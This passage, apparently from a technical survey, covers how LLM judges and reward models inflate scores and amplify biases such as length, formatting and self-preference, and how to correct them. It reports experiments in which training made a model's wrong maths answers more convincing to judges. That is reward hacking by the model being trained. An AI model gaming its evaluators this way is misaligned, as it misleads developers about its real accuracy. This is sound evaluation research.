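| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

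These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. The increase for Llama is modest, but the overall pattern suggests that the model did more than exploit a quirk in its own judgments. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were also shorter after training, so a preference for length doesn't explain the result.

Requiring several judges to agree during training didn't help. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, a larger judge not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

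The effect doesn't appear in every run. With Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five. Answers became longer in the three affected runs, whereas Qwen's accepted errors did not.

### Why the gap stays small for accurate models

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

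$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \le 1-a.$$

A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so it can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. The limit in the table is based on accuracy before training.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
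| Qwen3 8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, maths with written reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | – |

No judge can accept more than 100% of answers, so the informative result is how close training came to that limit when accuracy was low.

With written reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The overall figures were good more because the model gave few wrong answers than because the judge had improved. The gap could widen again if the developer moved on to harder problems, where the model made more mistakes. The written-reasoning result comes from a single run.

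### The same effect without training

Zhou reproduced the problem with best-of-n alone. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself, and unit tests showed which programs worked. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points with one candidate and by 59 points with 16. The true pass rate of the selected programs rose from 27% to 29%.

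Part of the wider gap is unavoidable because a judge with 16 candidates is more likely to find at least one program it accepts, so the acceptance rate of the selected programs would rise even with a good judge. Their true pass rate barely moved, which is more telling.

This is surprising at first, because in a separate test the same judge accepted 88% of working programs and only 45% of broken ones. Landesberg's distinction between comparing prompts and comparing answers to one prompt may explain it. The judge may recognise which problems the model tends to solve, but not which of the model's 16 attempts at a problem works.

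Changing the judge's prompt could reverse the direction of the error. When Llama 3.1 8B judged the same programs, the share of selected programs it accepted was 11 percentage points lower than the share that worked if the prompt was strict, and 72 points higher if it was lenient. A smaller test with another model, on 30 competition maths problems, also produced a gap of 35 points with 16 candidates.

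### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3 4B, the judge in the maths experiment, solved 93% of the problems when working alone, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers it was shown. When told to solve each problem itself before scoring, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced after training. The figure fell to 1.2% when Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer first, with the candidate answer still visible, and accepted the candidate only if the two matched.

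A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The observed rate of 71.9% is about ten times that limit, so the judge's solution must have depended on the answer it was judging, which Zhou calls anchoring.

The matching rule may also account for some of the improvement, because it replaces the judge's opinion with a direct comparison of two answers. The Gemma experiment doesn't isolate the effect of answering first, because the judge that solved the problems itself could also reason before answering and had up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had only 256.

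The method also prevented a false gain during training. In three runs where the judge worked without seeing the candidate answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy still didn't improve.

Having the judge answer first has two practical limits. First, the judge must be able to solve the problem. In the coding test, answering first narrowed the gap for an 8B judge from 38 to 23 percentage points, but widened it for the weak 1.7B judge from 59 to 64. Second, there must be a final answer to compare. An essay or a piece of advice has no single correct version, and a judge that wrote its own first might prefer candidates that resembled it.

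### Training on a model's own outputs without a judge

All these loops combine selection with training on the model's own outputs. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) examined what happens without a judge. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

The researchers first gave a model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, by training it on example answers. That model wrote new answers, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on all of these answers. They repeated this for several rounds, using GPT-4o mini to score the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted the trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

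Most traits persisted or faded. With enough data, one trait remained stable for 20 rounds. When the models wrote free-standing documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. Amplification in chat was sensitive to small changes in the setup. The optimistic trait grew when the researchers started with 24 examples but faded almost completely when they started with 26.

Roe and colleagues also repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown. When they reused the first trained model but changed the random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they retrained the first model as well, it grew in one of 170. Growth in these supervised experiments usually damaged the answers too, and one model ended up writing almost nothing except emoji.

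DPO gave a different result. The researchers always labelled the newest model's answers as chosen and the initial model's answers as rejected, then continued training the newest model. The optimistic trait grew under most settings, and a mystical, effusive tone grew strongly. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. The answers generally remained coherent, although sentences became much shorter in some runs.

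When each DPO round started again from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The exception was a run with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, where growth ended after the second round.

### Selection or self-training as the cause

The formula from the start of this section fits the supervised results. Without a judge, neither kind of answer has an advantage, so $q = \tfrac12$ and $p' = p$. The trait should persist, though imperfect imitation can make it fade. Training on a model's own outputs alone doesn't seem to amplify a trait reliably.

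Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, offer a small piece of supporting evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for one round on its own answers, without selecting among them, and its self-preference score fell from 0.258 to 0.193. Training on human answers reduced the score to −0.013.

Zhou's control supports the same conclusion. The model trained on its own outputs in both versions, but the judge's acceptance rate rose only when the judge chose those outputs. Together, these experiments suggest that a consistent preference is a more important cause than self-training, which carries the preference's effects into the next round.

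The DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues support this only indirectly, because the researchers decided in advance to always prefer the model with the trait, instead of having a judge choose the answers. A judge with a 65% preference would give a weaker and less consistent signal. Their supervised experiments had no selection, so they don't test the example of repeated best-of-2 either.

Continuing from the previous model also matters. In DPO, the penalty β applies to movement away from the reference policy, and in these experiments the reference was whichever model began the round. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, then after $t$ rounds

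$$\pi_t \propto \pi_0\, e^{t r/\beta} \quad\text{when training continues,}\qquad \pi_t \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta} \quad\text{when it restarts.}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and the 65% judge, continued training would raise the formatted share from 30% to 44%, 60% and 73% over three rounds. With restarts, it would rise to 44% in the first round and stay there. The penalty limits the change in each round in both cases, but it limits the total change only if the reference stays fixed.

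Continuing to train the same model does not by itself cause significant amplification. Roe and colleagues found none when they kept training one model on its own documents without restarting it.

Restarting from the original weights may not help with supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, because the new model still learns from answers that the previous model wrote and the judge selected. If it reproduces them exactly, the share of formatted answers still rises from 30% to 65% in five rounds.

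## Corrections to the judge, the labels and the selection rule

A developer who finds a bias can correct the judge's verdicts, the training labels made from them, or the rule that turns scores into a choice. Some corrections need only a longer prompt, while others need human labels or access to the judge's weights.

### Longer prompts and repeated verdicts

Soumik tested several ways of questioning a judge on 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers that people had also compared. One prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. Another asked for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. A third strategy used the plain prompt twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. The combined strategy did all of this in two calls. The table shows how often each strategy's verdicts matched the human ones.

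| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Step-by-step analysis | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The combined strategy clearly helped Claude, at about $0.015 per comparison, and Gemini Flash, at about $0.001. For Gemini Pro and GPT-4o, Soumik could not distinguish any strategy's effect from chance.

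Some of the improvement may come from judges calling more ties. People called 24% of these pairs a tie, but with the plain prompt, every judge except Claude called only 3% to 4% a tie. Under the combined strategy, Gemini Flash's tie rate rose from 4% to 16%, which is closer to the human rate but doesn't help anyone choose an answer. More ties can't explain Claude's gain, because its tie rate fell from 24% to 12%.

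Better agreement also didn't mean less bias. The next table gives the judges' preference for padded answers on the earlier scale from −1 to +1.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

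The combined strategy increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. Each score comes from only 50 pairs, so any one increase could be due to chance, but four are harder to explain that way. Claude's preference for Markdown also rose slightly, from +0.68 to +0.73, although step-by-step analysis alone had lowered it to +0.49. A developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with people could therefore end up with a judge that selects even longer answers than before.

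Asking in both orders can also reduce accuracy. It lowered GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks better. One answer in each LLMBar pair is always better, so every tie counts as an error. A developer building preference pairs can instead discard those with contradictory verdicts, which leaves less data but doesn't add wrong labels. Step-by-step analysis needs only one call and raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%.

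A developer can also tell the judge to ignore the feature. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested this on six open-weight judges and four benchmarks. Average accuracy was 56.8% with a single verdict, 60.0% when they averaged the verdicts from both orders, and 61.7% with an instruction to ignore length and position. In the experiments described earlier, making the judge answer the question first had a much larger effect for questions with a definite answer.

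### Training a judge on tempting wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues trained judges to resist the biases in their benchmark. They started with existing pairs of better and worse answers and had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers, each with subtle errors and a prominent biasing feature such as great length or a confident tone. GPT-4o then checked whether the original better answer was still the best, and this check removed 11.9% of the new examples.

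For judges that write out their verdicts, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching the labels. For reward models, they used the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(y^+)/\tau} + e^{s(y^-)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(\tilde y_i)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the judge's score, $y^+$ is the better answer, $y^-$ is the original worse one, and the $\tilde y_i$ are the new wrong answers. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. To lower the loss, the judge has to score the better answer above all the others at once.

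| Judge and training | Correct verdicts reversed by a biasing feature | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, written verdicts, ordinary training | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, written verdicts, bias-aware training | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B reward model, ordinary training | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B reward model, bias-aware training | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
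| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, ordinary training | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, bias-aware training | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the new examples. Adding them to the Qwen reward model's training without changing its loss function reduced the reversal rate from 33.3% to 14.4%.

The last column suggests that the training may have overcorrected. An unbiased judge should do about equally well on original and altered pairs, but the trained judges were five to seven points more accurate on the altered ones. GPT-4o had added the surface features only to wrong answers, so the judges may have learned to treat a confident tone or heavy formatting as evidence of an error. The benchmark can't detect this reversed bias, because it also adds the features to the worse answer. Filtering could also explain part of the difference, since the benchmark kept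 only the altered pairs that Gemini judged correctly. Adding the features to the better answer would test whether the bias has reversed.

The training also reduced general accuracy on JudgeBench, where agreement with the correct labels fell by about 3 to 4 points for all three judges. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. When the researchers raised the number of biased pairs from a quarter of the number of ordinary pairs to the same number, the reversal rate stayed at about 11% to 12%, but agreement on another benchmark, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

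### Removing a bias from a judge's activations

When a judge model reads an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. If some features correspond to directions in the space of activations, a developer can remove such a feature's influence without retraining the judge.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models. To find the direction for length, they averaged the final-layer activations for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. With $h$ for the activations of a new answer and $p$ for this direction, the correction is

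$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

If the reward is a linear function $w^\top h$, as is usual in such models, this lowers the reward by $(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The first factor measures how strongly the feature appears in the answer, and the second measures how much the model rewards it. The correction can therefore also raise the reward. For example, if the model penalizes long answers, $w^\top p$ is negative and their reward rises.

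Newer reward models can be biased against long answers, whereas the familiar bias is towards them. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school maths problems with two versions of a correct answer, one averaging 171 words and the other 477. An older model favoured the long version. Several newer ones were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was long, probably because their training data had been curated against wordiness. A standard length penalty would make these newer models worse, but removing the length direction narrowed the gap for both kinds of model.

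The same method reduced a bias against expressions of uncertainty, with no significant effect on general accuracy. This bias had lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". But Fein and colleagues found that the method did not remove sycophancy or preferences for particular models' writing styles, which did not correspond to a single direction.

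Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges, most of which compare answers rather than give each one a reward score. Removing the directions associated with length changed the average length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but left the judges' agreement with people unchanged. Position bias came partly from a few attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the text. Switching off the most influential heads reduced this bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads.

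To improve accuracy, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from a judge's activations. Across 50 judges and eight benchmarks, the probes were right 69.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the judges' verdicts averaged over both response orders. The advantage was largest where response length alone predicted the human label well, and it was close to zero elsewhere.

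Because of this pattern, a probe may merely learn a rule about length. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, a probe with access to more of the activations reached 84.6% accuracy, but always choosing the shorter answer would give 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, accuracy was 68.6%. That is still far above the judges' 45.6%, so the activations contained some information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect.

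Labels from a probe can also be used for DPO. In one LLMBar experiment, a small model trained on the judge's verdicts chose the human-preferred answer in 46.3% of 80 held-out pairs, compared with 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. On RewardBench 2, where the judge's verdicts were already good, the corresponding figures were 90.6%, 93.1% and 96.0%. These tests don't measure the trained models' own answers, so a preference for shorter answers could explain part of the gain on LLMBar.

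These methods require access to the judge's weights, which rules out judges available only through a company's interface. A probe also needs human labels for the kind of data the developer will use it on.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

A developer who can't change the judge can estimate its errors on a sample that people have also labelled. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to DPO. Let $\ell(\hat z)$ be the DPO loss on a pair with the judge's label and $\ell(z)$ the loss with the human label. The corrected loss is

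$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}} \ell(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} w_i\left[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\right].$$

The first sum is ordinary DPO on a large AI-labelled set of $N$ pairs. The second estimates how far the judge's errors distort the loss, using $n$ pairs that have both kinds of label. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if both sets of answers come from the same model. Otherwise it is larger for pairs that the model that generated the AI-labelled answers would be likely to produce.

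In the running example, the judge picks the formatted answer in 65% of mixed pairs, while people pick it in 50%. Let $u$ be the implicit reward of a formatted answer minus that of a plain one. Changing one label from plain to formatted changes the DPO loss by $-u$, so correcting the 15-point gap adds $0.15u$ to the average loss. The loss then reaches its minimum at $u = 0$ instead of 0.619, so training no longer pushes the model to add formatting.

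The result depends on how accurately the human sample measures that 15-point gap. A gap of that size means the judge and the human disagree on at least 15% of mixed pairs. Even if they disagree on only 15%, which is the best case, a sample of 500 mixed pairs gives a standard error of 1.6 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 1.6 points would move the formatted share at the optimum from 30% to 45%. A small $\beta$ therefore magnifies sampling errors in the correction just as it magnifies the bias.

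The judge's labels also have to match people's often enough to be worth correcting. An estimate of the same preference from people's labels alone would have a standard error of 2.2 points. If the judge disagreed with people on 40% of pairs, equally often in each direction, the correction alone would have a standard error of 2.8 points. A developer would then get a better estimate by ignoring the judge, although the larger set of prompts might help in other ways.

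Xia and colleagues used that rate in most of their experiments. They simulated a biased judge by flipping 40% of the labels at random, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. The table gives win rates against a reference answer or the model before DPO.

| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
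| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The first three rows show that the method copes with noisy labels, but they don't test bias, because random flips don't favour any feature. The last row is a better test of that, since its labels came from Qwen3 1.7B, a real judge with its own preferences. Qwen3 30B stood in for people and also judged the final answers. It agreed with the smaller model on 62.4% of pairs. The experiments didn't include a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels, so they don't show how much the judge's labels contributed.

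### Estimating the bias during training

*BA-DPO* (for bias-adjusted DPO), by Ferrara and colleagues, adds the bias to the DPO loss as something to estimate. The developer names a feature, and each annotator $k$ gets a number $\theta_k$ for how strongly they favour it. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(u + \theta_k\,\Delta)\right],$$

where $u$ is now the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The term $\Delta$ is 1 if only the chosen answer has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model and the $\theta_k$ together. With every $\theta_k$ at zero, the loss is ordinary DPO.

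With the 65% judge, $\theta = 0.619$ accounts for the whole preference. At $u = 0$, each pair that the formatted answer won then has a weight of 0.35, and each pair that the plain answer won has a weight of 0.65. The formatted answer won 65% of the mixed pairs and the plain answer won 35%, so their opposing effects on the model cancel.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this by planting a bias. They signed every answer in a public dataset with a first name associated with women or men and with Black or white Americans. Sixty simulated annotators, most of them biased towards particular names, then labelled the pairs. The table gives the probability that a model signs with a name from the favoured group, using the version of the method with one $\theta$ per feature for all annotators.

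| Model and favoured names | Before training | DPO | Bias-adjusted DPO | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, women's names | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Black-associated names | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, women's names | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Black-associated names | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 93% |

Before DPO, the model chose between the names almost evenly. Afterward, it chose the same name almost every time, and the correction removed 81% to 95% of that change. A signature adds nothing to the answer, so all of this drift is amplification. The correction didn't lower the answers' reward-model scores.

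The researchers also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 people. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and the correction brought them down to between 335 and 341, removing about half of the increase. The result may be weaker partly because the method classed an answer as long only if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, so smaller differences in length still counted as quality.

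The result for formatting was different. The people in MultiPref favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, but after adjustment for length, DPO raised the smaller model's Markdown rate only from 58% to 62%, an increase smaller than the margin of error.

All the annotators in these experiments were simulated or human. The loss would work the same way with an AI judge's labels, but Ferrara and colleagues haven't shown that it removes a real judge's biases. Those biases may vary by topic, and one number can't represent that variation. The supervised term that stopped Qian's essays from collapsing also modifies the DPO loss, but it doesn't estimate a bias.

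### Why votes can't separate shared bias from quality

The 65% judge's verdicts could mean that formatting adds 0.619 to an answer's true reward and the judge is unbiased, or that formatting adds nothing and the judge has a bias of 0.619. Any split of the 0.619 between true reward and judge bias fits the verdicts equally well, so collecting more labels from the same judge can't show which explanation is right.

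More annotators don't solve this. Suppose a second judge picks the formatted answer in 75% of mixed pairs, which corresponds to a total of 1.099. The second judge must then favour formatting by 0.48 more than the first, but both could be biased, or one could be unbiased. *BA-DPO* proves this in general. If annotators have enough comparisons in common, their votes determine the difference between any two annotators' biases, but not the biases themselves, because adding a constant $c$ to the reward for the feature and subtracting it from everyone's bias leaves the probability of every vote unchanged.

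The choice of $c$ strongly affects the trained model, because training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{c/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and 30% of answers are formatted before training, treating the whole 0.619 as bias keeps that share at 30%, while treating it all as quality raises the optimal share to 99.5%.

The developer must therefore choose a reference point that doesn't come from the votes. By default, the method starts training from the base policy with every bias set to zero. In the experiments, the estimated bias then accounted for most of the shared preference, which keeps the feature close to its original rate. This default works for signatures, but for length it can also remove an increase that users would have wanted, and it preserves any bias the base policy already had. Alternatively, the developer can set a target, such as equal use of men's and women's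 names.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest a third anchor, a small set of judgements from people known to be unbiased. Debiased DPO uses human labels in much the same way, and it inherits any bias the labellers share.

### Balancing length in the training data

Developers can also leave the judge's scores unchanged and change how they select examples. For supervised fine-tuning, they can group the examples by length and keep the same share of each group. AlpaGasus, for example, kept 18% of the Alpaca dataset. Keeping the highest-scoring 18% of each length group instead would give the selected data almost the same mix of lengths as the full dataset.

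For preference pairs, the developer can discard some pairs in which the longer answer won. Suppose the longer answer wins in 69% of pairs, as in the earlier example with five answers per prompt. To balance the two outcomes evenly, the developer would keep all 31% in which the shorter answer won and an equal number in which the longer answer won, or 62% of the data. If people prefer the longer answer in 60% of the same pairs, balancing evenly removes part of a justified preference. To match the human rate, the developer would keep about 78% of the data.

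The INF reward model's labels suggest that having equal numbers of longer and shorter chosen answers may not be enough. Developers can also balance the size of the length difference, for example by matching each pair whose chosen answer is about 50 words longer with a pair whose chosen answer is about 50 words shorter.

Balancing doesn't correct any labels. A judge biased towards longer answers usually picks the shorter one only when it is much better, but may pick the longer one when the two are nearly equal or the shorter one is better. These errors remain in the balanced data. The data can also still favour features that go with length, as Qian's essays showed.

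### Penalizing length or unusual answers in best-of-n

Length-regularized best-of-n returns the answer with the highest value of

$$\text{score} - \lambda \times \text{length}.$$

To compare penalties, measure both quantities in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt. If they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the correlation between length and the adjusted score is

$$\rho_\lambda = \frac{\rho-\lambda}{\sqrt{1-2\rho\lambda+\lambda^2}}.$$

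Replacing $\rho$ with $\rho_\lambda$ in the earlier formula $\rho\,s\,m_n$ gives the drift. The table uses the earlier example with four candidates, a standard deviation of 100 words and $\rho = 0.3$. It also assumes that true quality has a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's score and 0.2 with length.

| λ | Change in average length | Share of the possible quality gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +31 words | 50% |
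| 0.1 | +21 words | 49% |
| 0.3 | 0 words | 46% |
| 0.6 | −31 words | 38% |

Selection by true quality would add 21 words, so a penalty of about 0.1 removes the amplification and keeps the justified increase. A penalty of 0.3 removes all drift but modestly reduces quality, and 0.6 reverses the drift. If the judge's scores were unrelated to length, a penalty of 0.3 would shorten answers by about 30 words.

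In this example, even the small penalty slightly lowers quality, because the judge's scores are noisy and length carries a little information about quality that the scores don't capture. The least biased rule doesn't necessarily select the best answers on average.

Pessimistic best-of-n addresses errors that don't come from a known feature. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, because a judge is more likely to be wrong about text unlike its training data. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and the judge's error has a variance of 0.25 on ordinary answers and 4 on unusual ones. By the earlier formula for noisy scores, each point of score is worth 0.8 points of quality for an ordinary answer and 0.2 for an unusual one. If scores are measured from the average, plain best-of-n would choose an unusual answer with a score of 3 over an ordinary one with a score of 1.5, even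 though the unusual answer has an expected quality of 0.6 and the ordinary one 1.2.

An answer's log-probability under the base policy is one measure of how unusual the answer is. Because log-probability is summed over tokens, penalizing unusual answers this way would also penalize longer ones, though averaging over tokens avoids most of this effect.

Pessimism can't correct a judge's preference for a common feature. If 30% of the base policy's answers are formatted, the penalty on unusual answers barely affects formatting. Pessimism also rejects some answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

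### When several judges help

Averaging several judges' scores reduces errors that differ between them. If each of $k$ judges has an error variance of $v$ and the errors of any two have a correlation of $c$, the variance of the average error is

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

Averaging five judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 50%.

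Averaging across a panel of judges doesn't reduce a bias they all share. In Soumik's tests, all five judges preferred Markdown to some degree, with an average score of +0.53. Their length preferences partly cancelled, because two judges slightly preferred shorter answers, but the average was still +0.18. A panel may reduce self-preference more, because if each of five judges gives a bonus only to its own answers, the average bonus is a fifth as large.

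Majority voting can strengthen a preference that the judges share. Suppose five judges compare pairs of equally good answers, one formatted and one plain. If each judge picks the formatted answer 65% of the time, and their votes are otherwise independent, the majority picks it 76% of the time. Voting reduces the random variation that sometimes lets the plain answer win, but leaves the shared preference in place.

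Judges from different companies may also have more in common than their verdicts suggest, since Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a bias direction taken from one judge's activations could change another judge's score. In the planted-bias experiment, Ferrara and colleagues tried a method that gives more weight to the annotator groups whose labels the model fits worst. It removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because it responds to disagreement between groups and most of the annotators had the same bias. In Zhou's maths experiment, wrong answers still became more convincing when three judges were required to agree.

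Five judges cost about five times as much as one, so a developer should first use human-labelled pairs to check whether the judges make the same mistakes. If they do, the money is better spent on more human labels.

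## Testing whether a bias was removed or only moved

A developer who has corrected a judge, its labels or its selection rule needs to check the result. The most convenient grader is the judge that selected the data, but its verdict isn't a fair test. Take the running example of a judge with an unjustified 65% preference for formatting. If training raises the formatted share from $p$ to $p'$ and changes nothing else, the judge prefers the new model to the old one at a rate of

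$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac12 + (q-\tfrac12)(p'-p).$$

With $q = 0.65$ and a rise from 30% to 99.5%, the new model wins 60% of comparisons even though none of its answers are better. Grading with a different model helps only if that model lacks the preference, and models with a common history often share it.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that overrate a model because it learned from data produced by the judge or a related model. The paper distinguishes three relationships between the data generator and the judge: they are the same model, one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

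In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. They started from students without instruction training because that training might have included another model's output. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then acted as judges and compared the students' answers on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

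The preference leakage score measures how much more each judge favours its own student than the other judge does. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o gave its Mistral 7B student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% higher, in relative terms, than the two judges' average of 45.95%. For Gemini's student, Gemini's figure of 63.2% is 16.9% above the two judges' average. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are closely matched and there are no ties, the score roughly equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates.

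Both judges see the same answers, so a real difference in quality between the students doesn't by itself produce a positive score. The table gives the average over the two benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers added later.

| Pair of models | Score with Mistral 7B students | Score with Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
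| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The score doesn't show which judge is biased. To find out, three people compared the original three models' students on 100 questions. Measured against their judgments, Gemini favoured its own students most, then GPT-4o, then Llama. A score near zero doesn't show that either judge is unbiased, because two judges with the same bias would agree.

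The score was generally lower when the generator and judge were less closely related. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the pair and Mistral as the student, it was 23.6% when the generator and judge were the same model. It was 19.3% to 22.3% when a student wrote the training data for a second student and the original model judged that second student. It fell to 8.9% with judges from the same series as the generators (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to 2.8% with older related models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro).

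These results come from supervised fine-tuning on answers that the generator wrote. A further test used DPO, with GPT-4o and Gemini only labelling pairs of answers, which is closer to judge-based selection. The score was 5.2% with DPO, compared with 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that pairwise training is less prone to memorization. But the student also receives less from the generator under DPO, since it gets a single choice per pair instead of a full answer to every prompt.

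The 5.2% may also understate the problem, because the score misses any preference that GPT-4o and Gemini share, such as one for long answers.

Asking a judge to watch for its own students' answers is unlikely to help, because the three judges recognised those answers about as often as they would have by guessing. A small classifier, however, identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, which suggests that the students had learned recognisable patterns. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their format had almost the same effect.

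The researchers also tested remedies on human-labelled pairs in which GPT-4 judged its own students. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student than the other model. This excess was 17.8 points without a remedy, 18.3 with a warning in the prompt and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. A correction estimated from similar held-out examples reduced it to 7.3.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

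Even a fair grader can miss a problem if it checks only the feature that the developer corrected. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth and colleagues, tested this with a length penalty. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was a Skywork reward model's score minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

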